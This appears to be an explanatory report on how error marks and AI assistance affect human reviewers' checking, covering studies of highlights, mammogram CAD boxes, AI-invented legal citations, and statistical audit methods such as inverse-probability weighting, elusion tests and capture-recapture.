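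One of the three tasks shows how a mark might lead reviewers to miss an error elsewhere. The code was supposed to convert numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero to every answer. Only this zero was marked. Deleting it made the code pass all the tests, but the code still failed in one special case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers who had this mark submitted code with that remaining error, compared with two of the 11 who had no marks. These numbers are far too small to show a difference. But a reviewer of the battery report could easily correct a shaded sales figure and not the unshaded growth rate that depends on it.

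### Marks that reassure

Some marks are meant to make an answer easier to check, not to cast doubt on parts of it. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in their reasoning that came from the user's question, so that readers could trace them. The researchers then asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, allowing at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

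| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer (seconds) | 47 | 62 |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights made students about 25% faster and more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Their error detection rate fell from 72% to 55%. An answer can quote every fact from the question accurately and still contain bad reasoning, and the highlights may have made the reasoning look as sound as the facts.

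Highlights increase the total number of correct judgments once more than about 75% of answers are right. At the battery report's accuracy of 95%, students with highlights would judge 83% of answers correctly, compared with 78.5% for students without them. But the students with highlights would still miss 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for those without. A reviewer whose job is to catch errors should therefore not choose how to display a report based on the overall accuracy of her judgments.

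Marks meant to express doubt can also reassure people. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (May 2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang studied 192 people who each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four of them. Participants could follow links in the model's answers or search the web. A quarter saw plain answers. The others saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading that was darker on words where the model's uncertainty was higher.

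People who saw the shading agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for plain answers. They accepted more of its right answers (89% compared with 83%) but also more of its wrong ones (57% compared with 52%), and they scored no better on the questions. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-by-word cues gave people local reassurance. Readers may take shading on a few words to mean that the software checked the rest and found nothing wrong, but it can't detect falsehoods that a model repeats with full confidence.

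People who saw the diagram agreed with the model no more often than people who saw plain answers, but they checked less themselves. They followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw plain answers, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the diagram as a substitute for checking.

The loss may be smaller than it looks. People with the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right. They searched on wrong answers about as often as people without marks searched overall, so they may just have skipped searches that would have confirmed a right answer. But the diagram didn't improve their accuracy, so any guidance it gave them on where to search wasn't enough to correct more answers.

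### Marks on medical images

Psychologists have studied the drawbacks of marks for much longer in visual search, especially in breast cancer screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) tested its effects on people with no medical training, after teaching them to recognise tumours pasted into real breast X-rays.

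They first measured the effect of rarity on unmarked images. People missed 0.7% of tumours when half the images contained one, and 10.2% when only 2% did. Errors in the unmarked part of the battery report are about as rare as tumours were in the 2% condition.

A second group saw 5,000 images, of which 2% had tumours and some had red boxes. Of every ten tumours, six were inside a box, two were on an image with a box somewhere else, and two were on an image with no box. In later experiments, people looked for several kinds of tumour, some cancerous and some benign. The table gives the percentage of tumours people missed when tumours were rare. The last row is an average weighted by how common each case was.

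| | One kind of tumour | Several kinds (cancers only) |
|---|---|---|
| No boxes in the experiment | 10.2 | 20.0 |
| Tumour inside a box | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Tumour outside the box | 14.8 | 24.4 |
| No box on this image | 25.8 | 16.3 |
| All tumours, with boxes in use | 11.5 | 9.9 |

In the easier search, the boxes clearly did harm. People who saw them missed unboxed tumours about two and a half times as often as people who never saw boxes. This outweighed the benefit inside the boxes, so the total number of missed tumours was slightly higher than without them. By the formula above, if the miss rates stayed the same, the boxes would have had to contain about 69% of the tumours to reduce the total. They contained 60%, which is also the share of the battery report's errors that are in its recent figures.

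In the harder search, the boxes halved the total number of missed cancers. People missed a fifth of the cancers without boxes, so there was much more room for improvement, and the average miss rate for cancers outside the boxes hardly changed. But people also became much more willing to report a tumour, which makes the result less encouraging. With boxes, they reported one on about 36% of the healthy images, compared with 13% without. A reviewer who reacted the same way would delete or look up many correct statements.

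Boxes also affected how people judged the tumours they found. Of the cancers they found, people correctly judged 60% of those outside a box to be cancer, compared with 72% of those inside one. Kunar and colleagues suspect that people assumed anything outside the box was harmless. Cabrera and colleagues likewise suspect that people relied more on an AI when an item came without a description of the AI's weaknesses.

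Other visual search experiments mostly had similar results. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) compared people with and without marks in two experiments. People with marks missed unmarked targets more often in the first experiment but not in the second, which presented the marks differently. In both, they searched less of the image, so marks can narrow a search even when people don't miss more targets.

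Yeh and Wickens found a similar trade-off in displays that point soldiers towards possible targets. The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones.

Reviewers may miss some unmarked errors because they are looking for two different things at once. Wolfe and colleagues (2017) had people search simultaneously for particular objects and for anything in certain general categories, and people missed the general targets more often. A reviewer who looks for outdated sales figures while also staying alert for "anything else that is wrong" has much the same task. This may be because, as Kunar and colleagues describe, people who search for two kinds of target sometimes give up on the one they hold less clearly in mind. If so, even an error profile on a separate sheet, with no marks on the report, could make a reviewer worse at noticing other errors.

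The effect on professionals is less clear. Kunar and colleagues cite a small study in which radiologists missed more tumours in areas without marks, and other work in which both experts and novices became complacent about automated aids. They also accept that trained readers may resist misleading marks better than their participants did. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites a large comparison across screening centres that found no improvement when radiologists used CAD. More missed tumours in unmarked areas could explain this, but so could inaccurate marks.

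### How far do these results apply to reading?

A tumour in these experiments was easy to recognise once someone looked at it. People typically found one in about a second, and their main mistake was to stop searching too soon. A wrong sales figure, by contrast, looks like a right one, and a reviewer needs three minutes and a source to tell them apart. She will probably read every sentence of the report, so marks are unlikely to keep her from reading an unmarked error, but they can still keep her from checking it against a source.

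Text is also easier to search thoroughly than an image in one respect. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, note that people have no clear memory of where they have already looked in a scene. A reviewer can work through a report in order and tick off the statements she has checked. But a report, unlike an image, gives persuasive reasons for its claims.

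The size of the effect in mammograms is therefore a poor guide to its size in reports. The direction seems more likely to carry over, because people could infer about any material that the software would have marked an error if there had been one. But there is little direct evidence on text and code. The study of Dutch translations suggests a substantial effect, the programming study suggests none, and both measured edits. A better test would plant errors inside and outside the marked passages, then compare how many of each people caught with and without the marks.

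The effect of marks also depends on how much the reviewer has time to check. If she has only 20 checks and uses them all on recent figures, marks can't reduce her checking of the other 170 statements, because she wasn't going to check any of them. They could only make her less likely to notice something odd as she reads. If she has a whole day, she could check most of the report, so marks could lead her to skip many checks she would otherwise have made.

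### Can better marks reduce the cost?

**Graded marks** use stronger and weaker shades. In principle, they let a reviewer start with the most doubtful passages, and a pale shade on ordinary statements might keep the reviewer from thinking the software has cleared them. The programmers whom Vasconcelos and colleagues interviewed preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they thought would distract them. In laboratory work with mammograms, people acted more readily on marks with higher confidence values, especially when the marks were right. But the marks made them no better at telling images with signs of disease from images without.

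The evidence on text isn't encouraging either. The red shading that increased agreement with GPT-4o mini was graded, and people could adjust how much of it they saw. The translation study used marks of two strengths, for minor and major errors, and Dutch translators still made fewer changes elsewhere. Neither study compared graded marks with plain ones, so grading may have helped somewhat, but it didn't solve the problem.

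Warning people that the marks are fallible has little effect unless the warning is strong. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) found that a mild statement of the costs or benefits of CAD changed little. When people received a stronger warning and an explicit instruction not to use the marks, they missed fewer cancers on images where the marks were wrong and reported fewer cancers that weren't there. When cancers were rarer, the same warning reduced only the false reports. In every version, people still did worse when the marks were wrong. Warnings therefore seem to help least when unmarked errors are rare, which is when reviewers most need help, and telling reviewers to ignore the marks defeats the purpose of having them.

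The wording of the marks can matter too. Patterson and Kunar replaced the boxes with a message beside the image. In some experiments, a message appeared only when the software detected a possible cancer. In others, every image had one, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" where the software had found nothing. People relied too much on the messages in all of the experiments, so the boxes aren't the only cause of the problem. They missed fewer cancers when the message was definite ("Cancer Present", not "Cancer Likely") and appeared only when the software detected a possible cancer. By analogy, software that marks doubtful statements in a report should not also put a green tick on the others. Definite wording is harder to adopt, because "This figure is wrong" would be false for most of the recent figures in the battery report.

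**An unaided first reading** has better support. Radiologists who use CAD are normally supposed to examine the image without marks first, then look again with the marks on. Patterson and Kunar report that, in laboratory studies, people detected cancers better this way than when they saw the marks from the start. The reviewer could likewise read the report without marks and note the statements she doubts before the marks can influence her. She would then turn the marks on and decide what to check.

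People may read less carefully the first time if they know that help is coming. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, designed a search experiment to look for this effect, and *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* acknowledges it as a possible drawback of the method. A first reading also takes time. If it takes 15 minutes of the reviewer's hour, she has time for 15 checks instead of 20. At the rates in the battery report, she would have found one wrong figure on average in the five checks she gives up, or 0.75 at a detection rate of 75%. To make up for this, the first reading has to lead her to at least that many errors she would otherwise have missed, which is unlikely if the errors outside the profile look like everything around them.

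Another option is to have a reviewer work without seeing the marks. Patterson and Kunar cite recent breast-screening research in which an AI read the images independently, as a second reader alongside a person. The results were comparable to those of two human readers, and sometimes better. A company could similarly have one person check the passages the software marks and another review an unmarked copy. This takes two people, but the second reviewer can't mistake a missing mark for a sign that a statement is right.

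## What happened when lawyers learned to check for invented citations?

Lawyers have known since 2023 that language models invent court cases, and judges have repeatedly told them to check for this. Few AI weaknesses are as well known in any profession, so law is a good place to see what knowing about a weakness changes.

Invented citations became notorious through *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a case in the Southern District of New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. His lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these, Mata's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whom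 the fake opinions named as author.

The filing that made the news for its invented cases also misrepresented case law. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, which records court decisions about such errors, lists seven misrepresentations in the filing, along with ten invented items and one false quotation.

### What do lawyers have to verify?

American lawyers were already responsible for the legal claims in anything they signed. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applied this responsibility to their use of AI. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the opinion tells law firms to set clear policies and says that the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. A firm could therefore use something like an error profile to decide what to check.

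Newer rules are more specific. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes two proposals. The State Bar of California wants lawyers to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, and in Texas anyone signing a filing would have to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings (what the cited courts decided) are not fabricated. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a special rule on AI and decided against it.

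### Did the errors stop?

Lawyers didn't quickly stop filing invented citations. Vaquill counted the American entries in Charlotin's database that involve a lawyer and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to mid-October. Nearly all came after *Mata* had made the problem famous.

Lawyers were also using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier, so the error rate per AI-assisted filing may have fallen even as the count rose. But not everyone who knew about the weakness checked for it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) notes that some lawyers told courts they hadn't had time to check. People representing themselves, who often don't know that AI can invent cases, are the largest American group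 in the database, with 885 entries.

By 23 November 2026 the database held 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of cases per quarter has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline.

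The latest figures will probably rise, because some decisions enter the database late. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its cases date from the last quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be older decisions. Late additions may also shrink the fall from the first quarter to the third.

Demir gives a count for one type of error, citing a real authority for something it doesn't support, which occurred in 933 of 2,203 matters (42%). One matter can involve several types of error, so the other 58% do not all involve invented cases. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (January 2026) looked at the 719 incidents then in the database and found that invented citations were the most common problem, though misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

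### A cheap check and a costly one

Checking whether a case exists takes little time and no legal training. An American citation usually gives the volume and page where the decision appears, so anyone can look it up. The Free Law Project, the non-profit where Hicks works, offers a free lookup page and a program that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations.

Looking up a citation doesn't always show whether the case is real. An invented case may carry the volume and page number of a real but unrelated one, so the checker has to compare the names too. Free databases also lack some genuine cases. When Liu and colleagues had AI models check citations, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of the genuine ones missing from the free database. Invented cases can also get into databases. Judge Castel attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling in *Mata*, and the two main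 paid research services, Westlaw and Lexis, added its full text, with working links, then removed it within days.

Finding out whether a case supports a claim is much more work, because somebody has to read the decision and understand the argument. Hicks matches each kind of error with what catches it:

| Error | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A free lookup |
| The case is real but doesn't support the claim | A careful reading of the case |
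| A later court overturned the case or set it aside | A citator, a service (usually paid) that tracks what later courts did with a decision |
| The argument gives away a point the client could have kept | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Suppose that a brief contains 40 citations, of which 2% are invented and 8% misdescribe a real case. A lookup takes half a minute and always exposes an invented case. Reading a decision takes 15 minutes, and the lawyer recognises 70% of the misdescriptions. With these invented numbers, the two checks find

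- lookup: 0.02 × 1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04 errors per minute
- reading: 0.08 × 0.7 ÷ 15 = 0.004 errors per minute

The lookup finds about ten times as many errors per minute as reading the decisions, although misdescriptions are four times as common as invented citations. The lawyer should therefore do all 40 lookups first, which takes 20 minutes. But on average the lookups find only 0.8 of the brief's four errors. Reading all 40 decisions would find another 2.2 and take ten hours. A lawyer who doesn't have ten hours should start with the decisions that matter most to the argument, since an error there would harm the client most.

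A lawyer can also fix the notorious error, fabrication, and still misdescribe the cases. In January 2026, a lawyer in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* filed a brief that an AI tool had revised. The brief cited real cases but included some invented quotations. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery (2026), the lawyer's corrected version removed the quotation marks from the erroneous statements of law. *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) explains that this version still described the cases inaccurately, and the lawyer continued to insist that the authorities were real and supported the argument.

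Lack of training doesn't explain this. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500. An Oregon court had already called a similar correction a cover-up in December 2025, after lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law that went with them.

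### Research tools that search real cases

Many lawyers now use research tools that search a legal database and write an answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. These tools are more likely to cite a real source that doesn't support the claim than to invent a source, as *HalluHard* found for web search.

In *Hallucination Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested commercial tools of this kind from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They registered their method before collecting results, which kept them from choosing a convenient measure afterwards. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it. Demir reports that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, although sellers had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations. In a separate study, general-purpose models hallucinated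 at least 58% of the time.

The products that Magesh and colleagues tested are now old, and their error rates shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the problem remains. In April 2026 a federal appeals court considering a lawyer's use of Westlaw's CoCounsel warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. In October another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Hicks reports that the legal AI company Harvey recently tested AI-written briefs and found that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside.

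Demir's own test directly measures the harmful kind of error. American judges often follow a citation with a short note in brackets on what the cited court decided. An existing dataset contains 5,314 passages with these notes removed, and a model must choose the right note for each from five similar candidates. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and for 1,670 passages replaced the right note with one from another case, which made "none of these" the correct answer.

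Six ordinary language models still chose one of the wrong notes in 38% to 86% of those passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o mini, by far the oldest, did worst. These models are cheap and ran with little or no reasoning, and the wrong notes closely resembled the right ones, so a leading model writing a real brief should do better. But a model that gives a close but wrong answer instead of none will produce the kind of citation that a lookup can't catch.

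Software can take over part of the reading. Demir also tried "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. Demir accepted the best language model's answer only when a decision model agreed and sent the rest to a person, which halved the number of wrong citations.

Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs written before 2022 and had AI models with search tools look for them. GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misdescribed cases, which take more work to check. It found only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error, so a lawyer using it would spend much of her time on false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's coding tool, was correct in 76% of its flags but found only 63% of the errors. False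 alarms would be more common in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer than in the test excerpts, half of which contained one.

### Did checking change which errors remain?

The Fifth Circuit observed in *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026) that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Lawyers may have learned to remove invented cases while still missing errors about real ones. The court's impression fits that explanation, but the counts don't establish it. Demir's 42% is from a single point in time, with no earlier share for comparison, and misdescribed cases were already common in *Mata*.

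A clear shift in the database could have more than one cause, because the database contains only errors that someone caught. Suppose that in each of two years, AI tools put an invented case into 100 briefs and a misdescribed case into another 100. Courts notice half of the invented cases they receive and a tenth of the misdescribed ones. In the first year, nobody checks before filing, so the database shows 50 invented and 10 misdescribed cases. In the second year, lawyers remove 80 of the invented cases before filing, so it shows 10 of each. The total has fallen from 60 to 20, and the share of misdescribed cases has risen from 17% to 50%. The models made the same errors in both years, and courts missed 90 misdescribed cases each year.

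Testing the models directly avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that were invented or had the wrong case name was about 25% for GPT-3.5, 1.2% for the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, and 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to verify.

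Better models therefore probably don't explain any shift that courts had noticed by February 2026, at least among people who used ChatGPT's default model. It seems more likely that lawyers were checking citations or had moved to tools that search real cases. Charlotin's explanation is more plausible for the fall in cases during 2026. A Stanford study found that the newest models almost never cite works that don't exist, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky's report in the Russian magazine TechInsider, though that finding isn't specific to court cases.

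None of this evidence settles whether looking for invented cases makes lawyers worse at noticing misdescribed ones. *Leiske* is consistent with that effect, but the lawyer admitted that he hadn't verified the citations at all before filing, so his first brief wasn't an example of checking for the wrong error. A fair test would compare lawyers who had just looked up every citation with lawyers who hadn't, and count how many misdescribed cases each group caught.

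## How can errors outside the profile be found and counted?

A database of court decisions contains only the errors that somebody caught, and so do a company's own records. If reviewers check only the kinds of claims listed in the error profile, they will record only errors that the profile already covers.

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 30 of the 200 claims inside the profile and 10 of the other 800 are wrong, so the profile contains 75% of the errors. Reviewers who use all 200 checks inside the profile find only those 30 errors and would calculate its share as 100%. If the profile is outdated and contains only four of the 40 errors, its true share is 10%, but the reviewers would still calculate 100%.

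This is the selective labels problem, which arises when people learn the outcome only for cases that an earlier decision selected. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) gave the example of bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them. Medicine has long had a similar problem called verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the definitive test.

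### How a profile can confirm itself

The problem grows when the records also decide where people look next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed software that sends police to places where they have found crime before. Their model is an urn of coloured balls:

1. Red balls stand for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B.
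2. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends an officer to the neighbourhood of that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of visits each one gets settles at a random level that depends on the urn's starting balls. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, nearly all visits eventually go to B. In the model, reports from residents reduce this effect but don't remove it. They reduce it because they reach the records wherever the officer is.

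Reviewers who chose between two slices in this way would check only the one with the 11% error rate. With a small checking budget, that would be a good use of their time. But they would no longer record new errors from the other slice, so they wouldn't notice if its error rate rose to 30%.

### How much can random audits reveal?

Suppose the reviewers move 40 of their 200 checks to random audits outside the profile. If the profile is current and 1.25% of the claims outside it are wrong, they find on average 24 errors inside the profile and half an error outside it. That is 5.5 fewer in total than before, but they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one error outside the profile. If the profile is outdated and 4.5% of those claims are wrong, the chance is about 84%.

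One error is therefore only weak evidence that the profile is outdated. Three would be much stronger evidence, because 40 audits would find three or more errors about 1% of the time if the profile is current and 27% of the time if it is outdated.

Finding no errors in a small sample is also weak evidence that errors are rare. If 7% of the claims outside the profile were wrong, reviewers who audited 40 of them would still find no errors about one time in 20. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1%, they would need to audit about 300 claims and find no errors.

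A company therefore has to pool the results of many reports. Eight reports with 40 audits each give 320 audits, which would find four errors on average if the true rate were 1.25%. After finding four errors, the company could conclude that the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 3.2%, which is enough to rule out 4.5%. But all eight reports have to come from the same version of the model with the same tools and settings, so a company whose model changes every month may never collect enough audits.

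An audit also counts only the errors that the auditor recognises, so the right specialist should audit the claims and spend more time on them than an ordinary check would take. The auditor should work from an unmarked copy.

### Estimating the total number of errors

With 40 audits, the 200 checks find 24.5 errors on average, so about 12% of the checked claims are wrong. Applying this rate to all 1,000 claims would give about 120 errors, three times the true number, because the reviewers deliberately checked the claims most likely to be wrong.

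Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. Each error counts as 1 divided by the probability that the reviewers would check that claim:

- Inside the profile, they check 160 of 200 claims, or 80%, so each error counts as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.
- Outside it, they check 40 of 800 claims, or 5%, so each error counts as 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20.

On average, the estimate is 24 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 20 = 40, which is correct. The estimate for a single report is rough, because each out-of-profile error the audits find adds 20. It will be about 30 if they find none and about 50 if they find one.

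Ensign and colleagues corrected the urn model with a version of the same idea. If 90% of visits go to A, the software discards 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in B. In simulations based on data from Oakland, California, the uncorrected model sent every visit to the neighbourhood with more crime, which should have received 56.7% of them. The corrected model settled close to that share.

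The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year in great detail, and audits others because they look likely to understate the tax owed. Only the random audits supply data for its estimate of unreported tax and for the risk model that helps select the other returns.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They used returns that the IRS had already audited at random, so they knew the result for every return. A program selected 600 returns a year and estimated the average underpayment across all the returns. The table shows the results over nine years of data. Bias is how far off the estimates were on average, and spread is how much they varied between 20 runs.

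| How the program selected returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, with about 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| By chance, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Purely targeted selection found the most money, though its lead over the next two methods could be due to chance. It didn't get stuck the way Ensign and colleagues' urn model did. Henderson and colleagues suggest that errors in its predictions and yearly changes in the returns led it to select a wide variety of cases. All the methods also started with two years of random audits. The main harm of purely targeted selection was a biased estimate of the total. Choosing a small share of cases at random removed more than half of that bias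 and reduced revenue by about 5%.

In the third method, every return had a known chance of selection, so the program could use inverse-probability weighting. The weighted estimates were right on average but often far off in a single run, like the estimate from 40 audits.

### Which claims should people check to get the best estimate?

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, worked out how to get the most accurate estimate from a fixed number of checks. In their method, a model first predicts the answer for every item, and people then check some of the items. The estimate is the average over all items of

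prediction + (true answer − prediction) ÷ probability of a check

where the second part applies only to the items that people check. Bad predictions don't bias the result, because the checks correct them, but they do make it less precise.

Reviewers should ideally check each claim with a probability proportional to the expected size of the error in its prediction. If the prediction is the probability p that a claim is wrong, the expected size is √(p × (1 − p)). This is 0.36 for claims inside the profile and 0.11 for the others, so reviewers should be about three times as likely to check a claim inside the profile. With 200 checks, they would check 89 claims inside the profile and 111 outside it.

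The table compares this division with the others. The last column shows how far the estimated total typically is from the true 40.

| Checks inside the profile | Checks outside | Errors found | Typical miss in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 30 | No estimate possible |
| 160 | 40 | 24.5 | 14 |
| 89 | 111 | 15 | 10 |
| About 40 (all checks random) | About 160 | 8 | 12 |

The best division for counting errors therefore finds only half as many errors as the best division for catching them. A company that wants to do both might use 160 and 40 in most reports, and the more even division in the first few reports after an update, when it knows least about the error rates.

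Zrnic and Candès tested their method on a Pew Research Center survey about the 2020 US election. A model used people's age, education, political affiliation and other background to predict whether they approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. The method mostly used answers from people the model was unsure about. For an equally precise estimate, it needed over 85% fewer answers than a random survey without a model, and about 25% fewer than a random survey combined with the model's predictions. Most of the saving therefore came from the predictions. In a similar test with census data on age and income, choosing whom to ask saved much more, over 60%.

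The method can badly miscount errors if the model is overconfident. If a wrong claim has a 0.1% chance of being checked and a reviewer finds the error, that one error counts as about 1,000. Zrnic and Candès therefore combine their rule with random selection, so that every item has a reasonable chance of being checked.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) used the same election survey but trained the model on only a small amount of data, which made its uncertainty scores poor. Choosing people by these scores then gave a less precise estimate than choosing them at random. Their solution uses the first part of the budget to measure how good the scores are, and relies more on random selection if they are bad. In their tests, this combined method was essentially never worse than either of the others, although a badly chosen safety margin can push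 it too far towards one of them.

### How much checking would guarantee a low error rate?

Some companies may care less about the exact number of errors than about keeping it below a limit. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, describe a method for this. The user chooses a limit, such as 5% of items wrong, and a probability of meeting it, such as 95%. The method then works as follows:

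1. Give every item an uncertainty score.
2. Have experts check a random sample of all the items, including those on which the model is confident.
3. For each possible cutoff score, use the sample to calculate a cautious upper limit on the errors that would remain if experts checked only the items above the cutoff.
4. Choose the cutoff that saves the most work while keeping this upper limit within 5%, and have experts check everything above it.

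The guarantee holds even if the scores are useless, because the random sample will reveal the errors among the confident answers. Bad scores only mean experts have to check more items.

Candès and colleagues tried the method on texts that GPT-4o had labelled, using the model's stated confidence and a limit of 5%. They compared it with a simple rule in which experts check every item with at least 10% uncertainty.

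| What GPT-4o labelled | Wrong with no checks | Expert checks saved by the method | Checks saved by the simple rule | Errors left by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 14% | 18% | 3.0% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28% | 63% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation in headlines | 18.6% | 18% | 50% | 7.1% |

The simple rule saved more work but exceeded the 5% limit on two of the three tasks, and a user without the correct answers couldn't have known which two. The new method saved about 60% of the checks with an image-recognition model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. GPT-4o is an old model, and a more accurate one with better confidence scores should save more work.

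A profile can take the place of the scores, but the guarantee may require more checks than the budget allows. Suppose the company wants at most 2% of the 1,000 claims to be wrong after review. If the reviewers check and correct all the in-profile claims, up to 20 of the other 800 can be wrong. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 20 are wrong, the reviewers need to check more than 100 of the 800 at random, even if they find no errors. Since ten of the 800 are wrong, a sample of that size would contain at least one error about three times out of four, and the reviewers would then need to check still more claims.

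### The elusion test

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search millions of emails for evidence that the other side is entitled to see. They usually search for certain words and read the results, so they never see relevant emails that use different words. An elusion test checks a random sample of the documents that the search did not return or that reviewers judged irrelevant. The elusion rate is the fraction of that sample that is relevant.

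According to FindLaw's copy of *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 court order in a patent case, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the documents left over from its search and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. With 662,502 documents left over by the time of the order, even this low rate implied that the search had missed about 530 relevant ones, compared with the 54 the company had just handed over. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the number missed could plausibly have been anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

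O2COOL then asked for a search that included two people's names. The search found 28 more documents, all relevant and none in the sample. The sample covered only about one document in 250, so there was roughly a 90% chance that it would contain none of those 28. The official who wrote the order questioned the test's reliability because of these documents, but the sample could still estimate how many documents were missing, even though it was a poor way to find them.

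The order also notes that Deal Genius had collected hundreds of thousands of irrelevant emails, which made the elusion rate look low. Similarly, the error rate outside the profile falls if the model adds pages of correct description, even though the number of errors stays the same. Reviewers should therefore compare the estimated number of missed errors with the number they found. In the example with 1,000 claims and an outdated profile, reviewers who check only inside the profile find four errors and miss 36, although only 4.5% of the claims outside the profile are wrong.

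Reviewers also make mistakes about the items they check. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* that an elusion sample alone can overstate how much of the relevant material a review found. It recommends also sampling the documents reviewers have already judged relevant or irrelevant. A company could do the same by having a second person recheck some of the claims the first reviewer accepted.

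### What if two reviewers check the same claims?

A second reviewer also makes it possible to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what fraction of a new catch is marked.

Suppose that two reviewers check the same claims separately. The first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, of which six are the same. The first reviewer therefore found six of the second reviewer's ten errors, or 60%. If the first reviewer found 60% of all the errors, there must be 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. In general,

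total errors = errors found by the first × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both

Together, the reviewers found 16 different errors, so about four remain. The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. With five errors in common, the estimated total would have been 24, and with seven, about 17.

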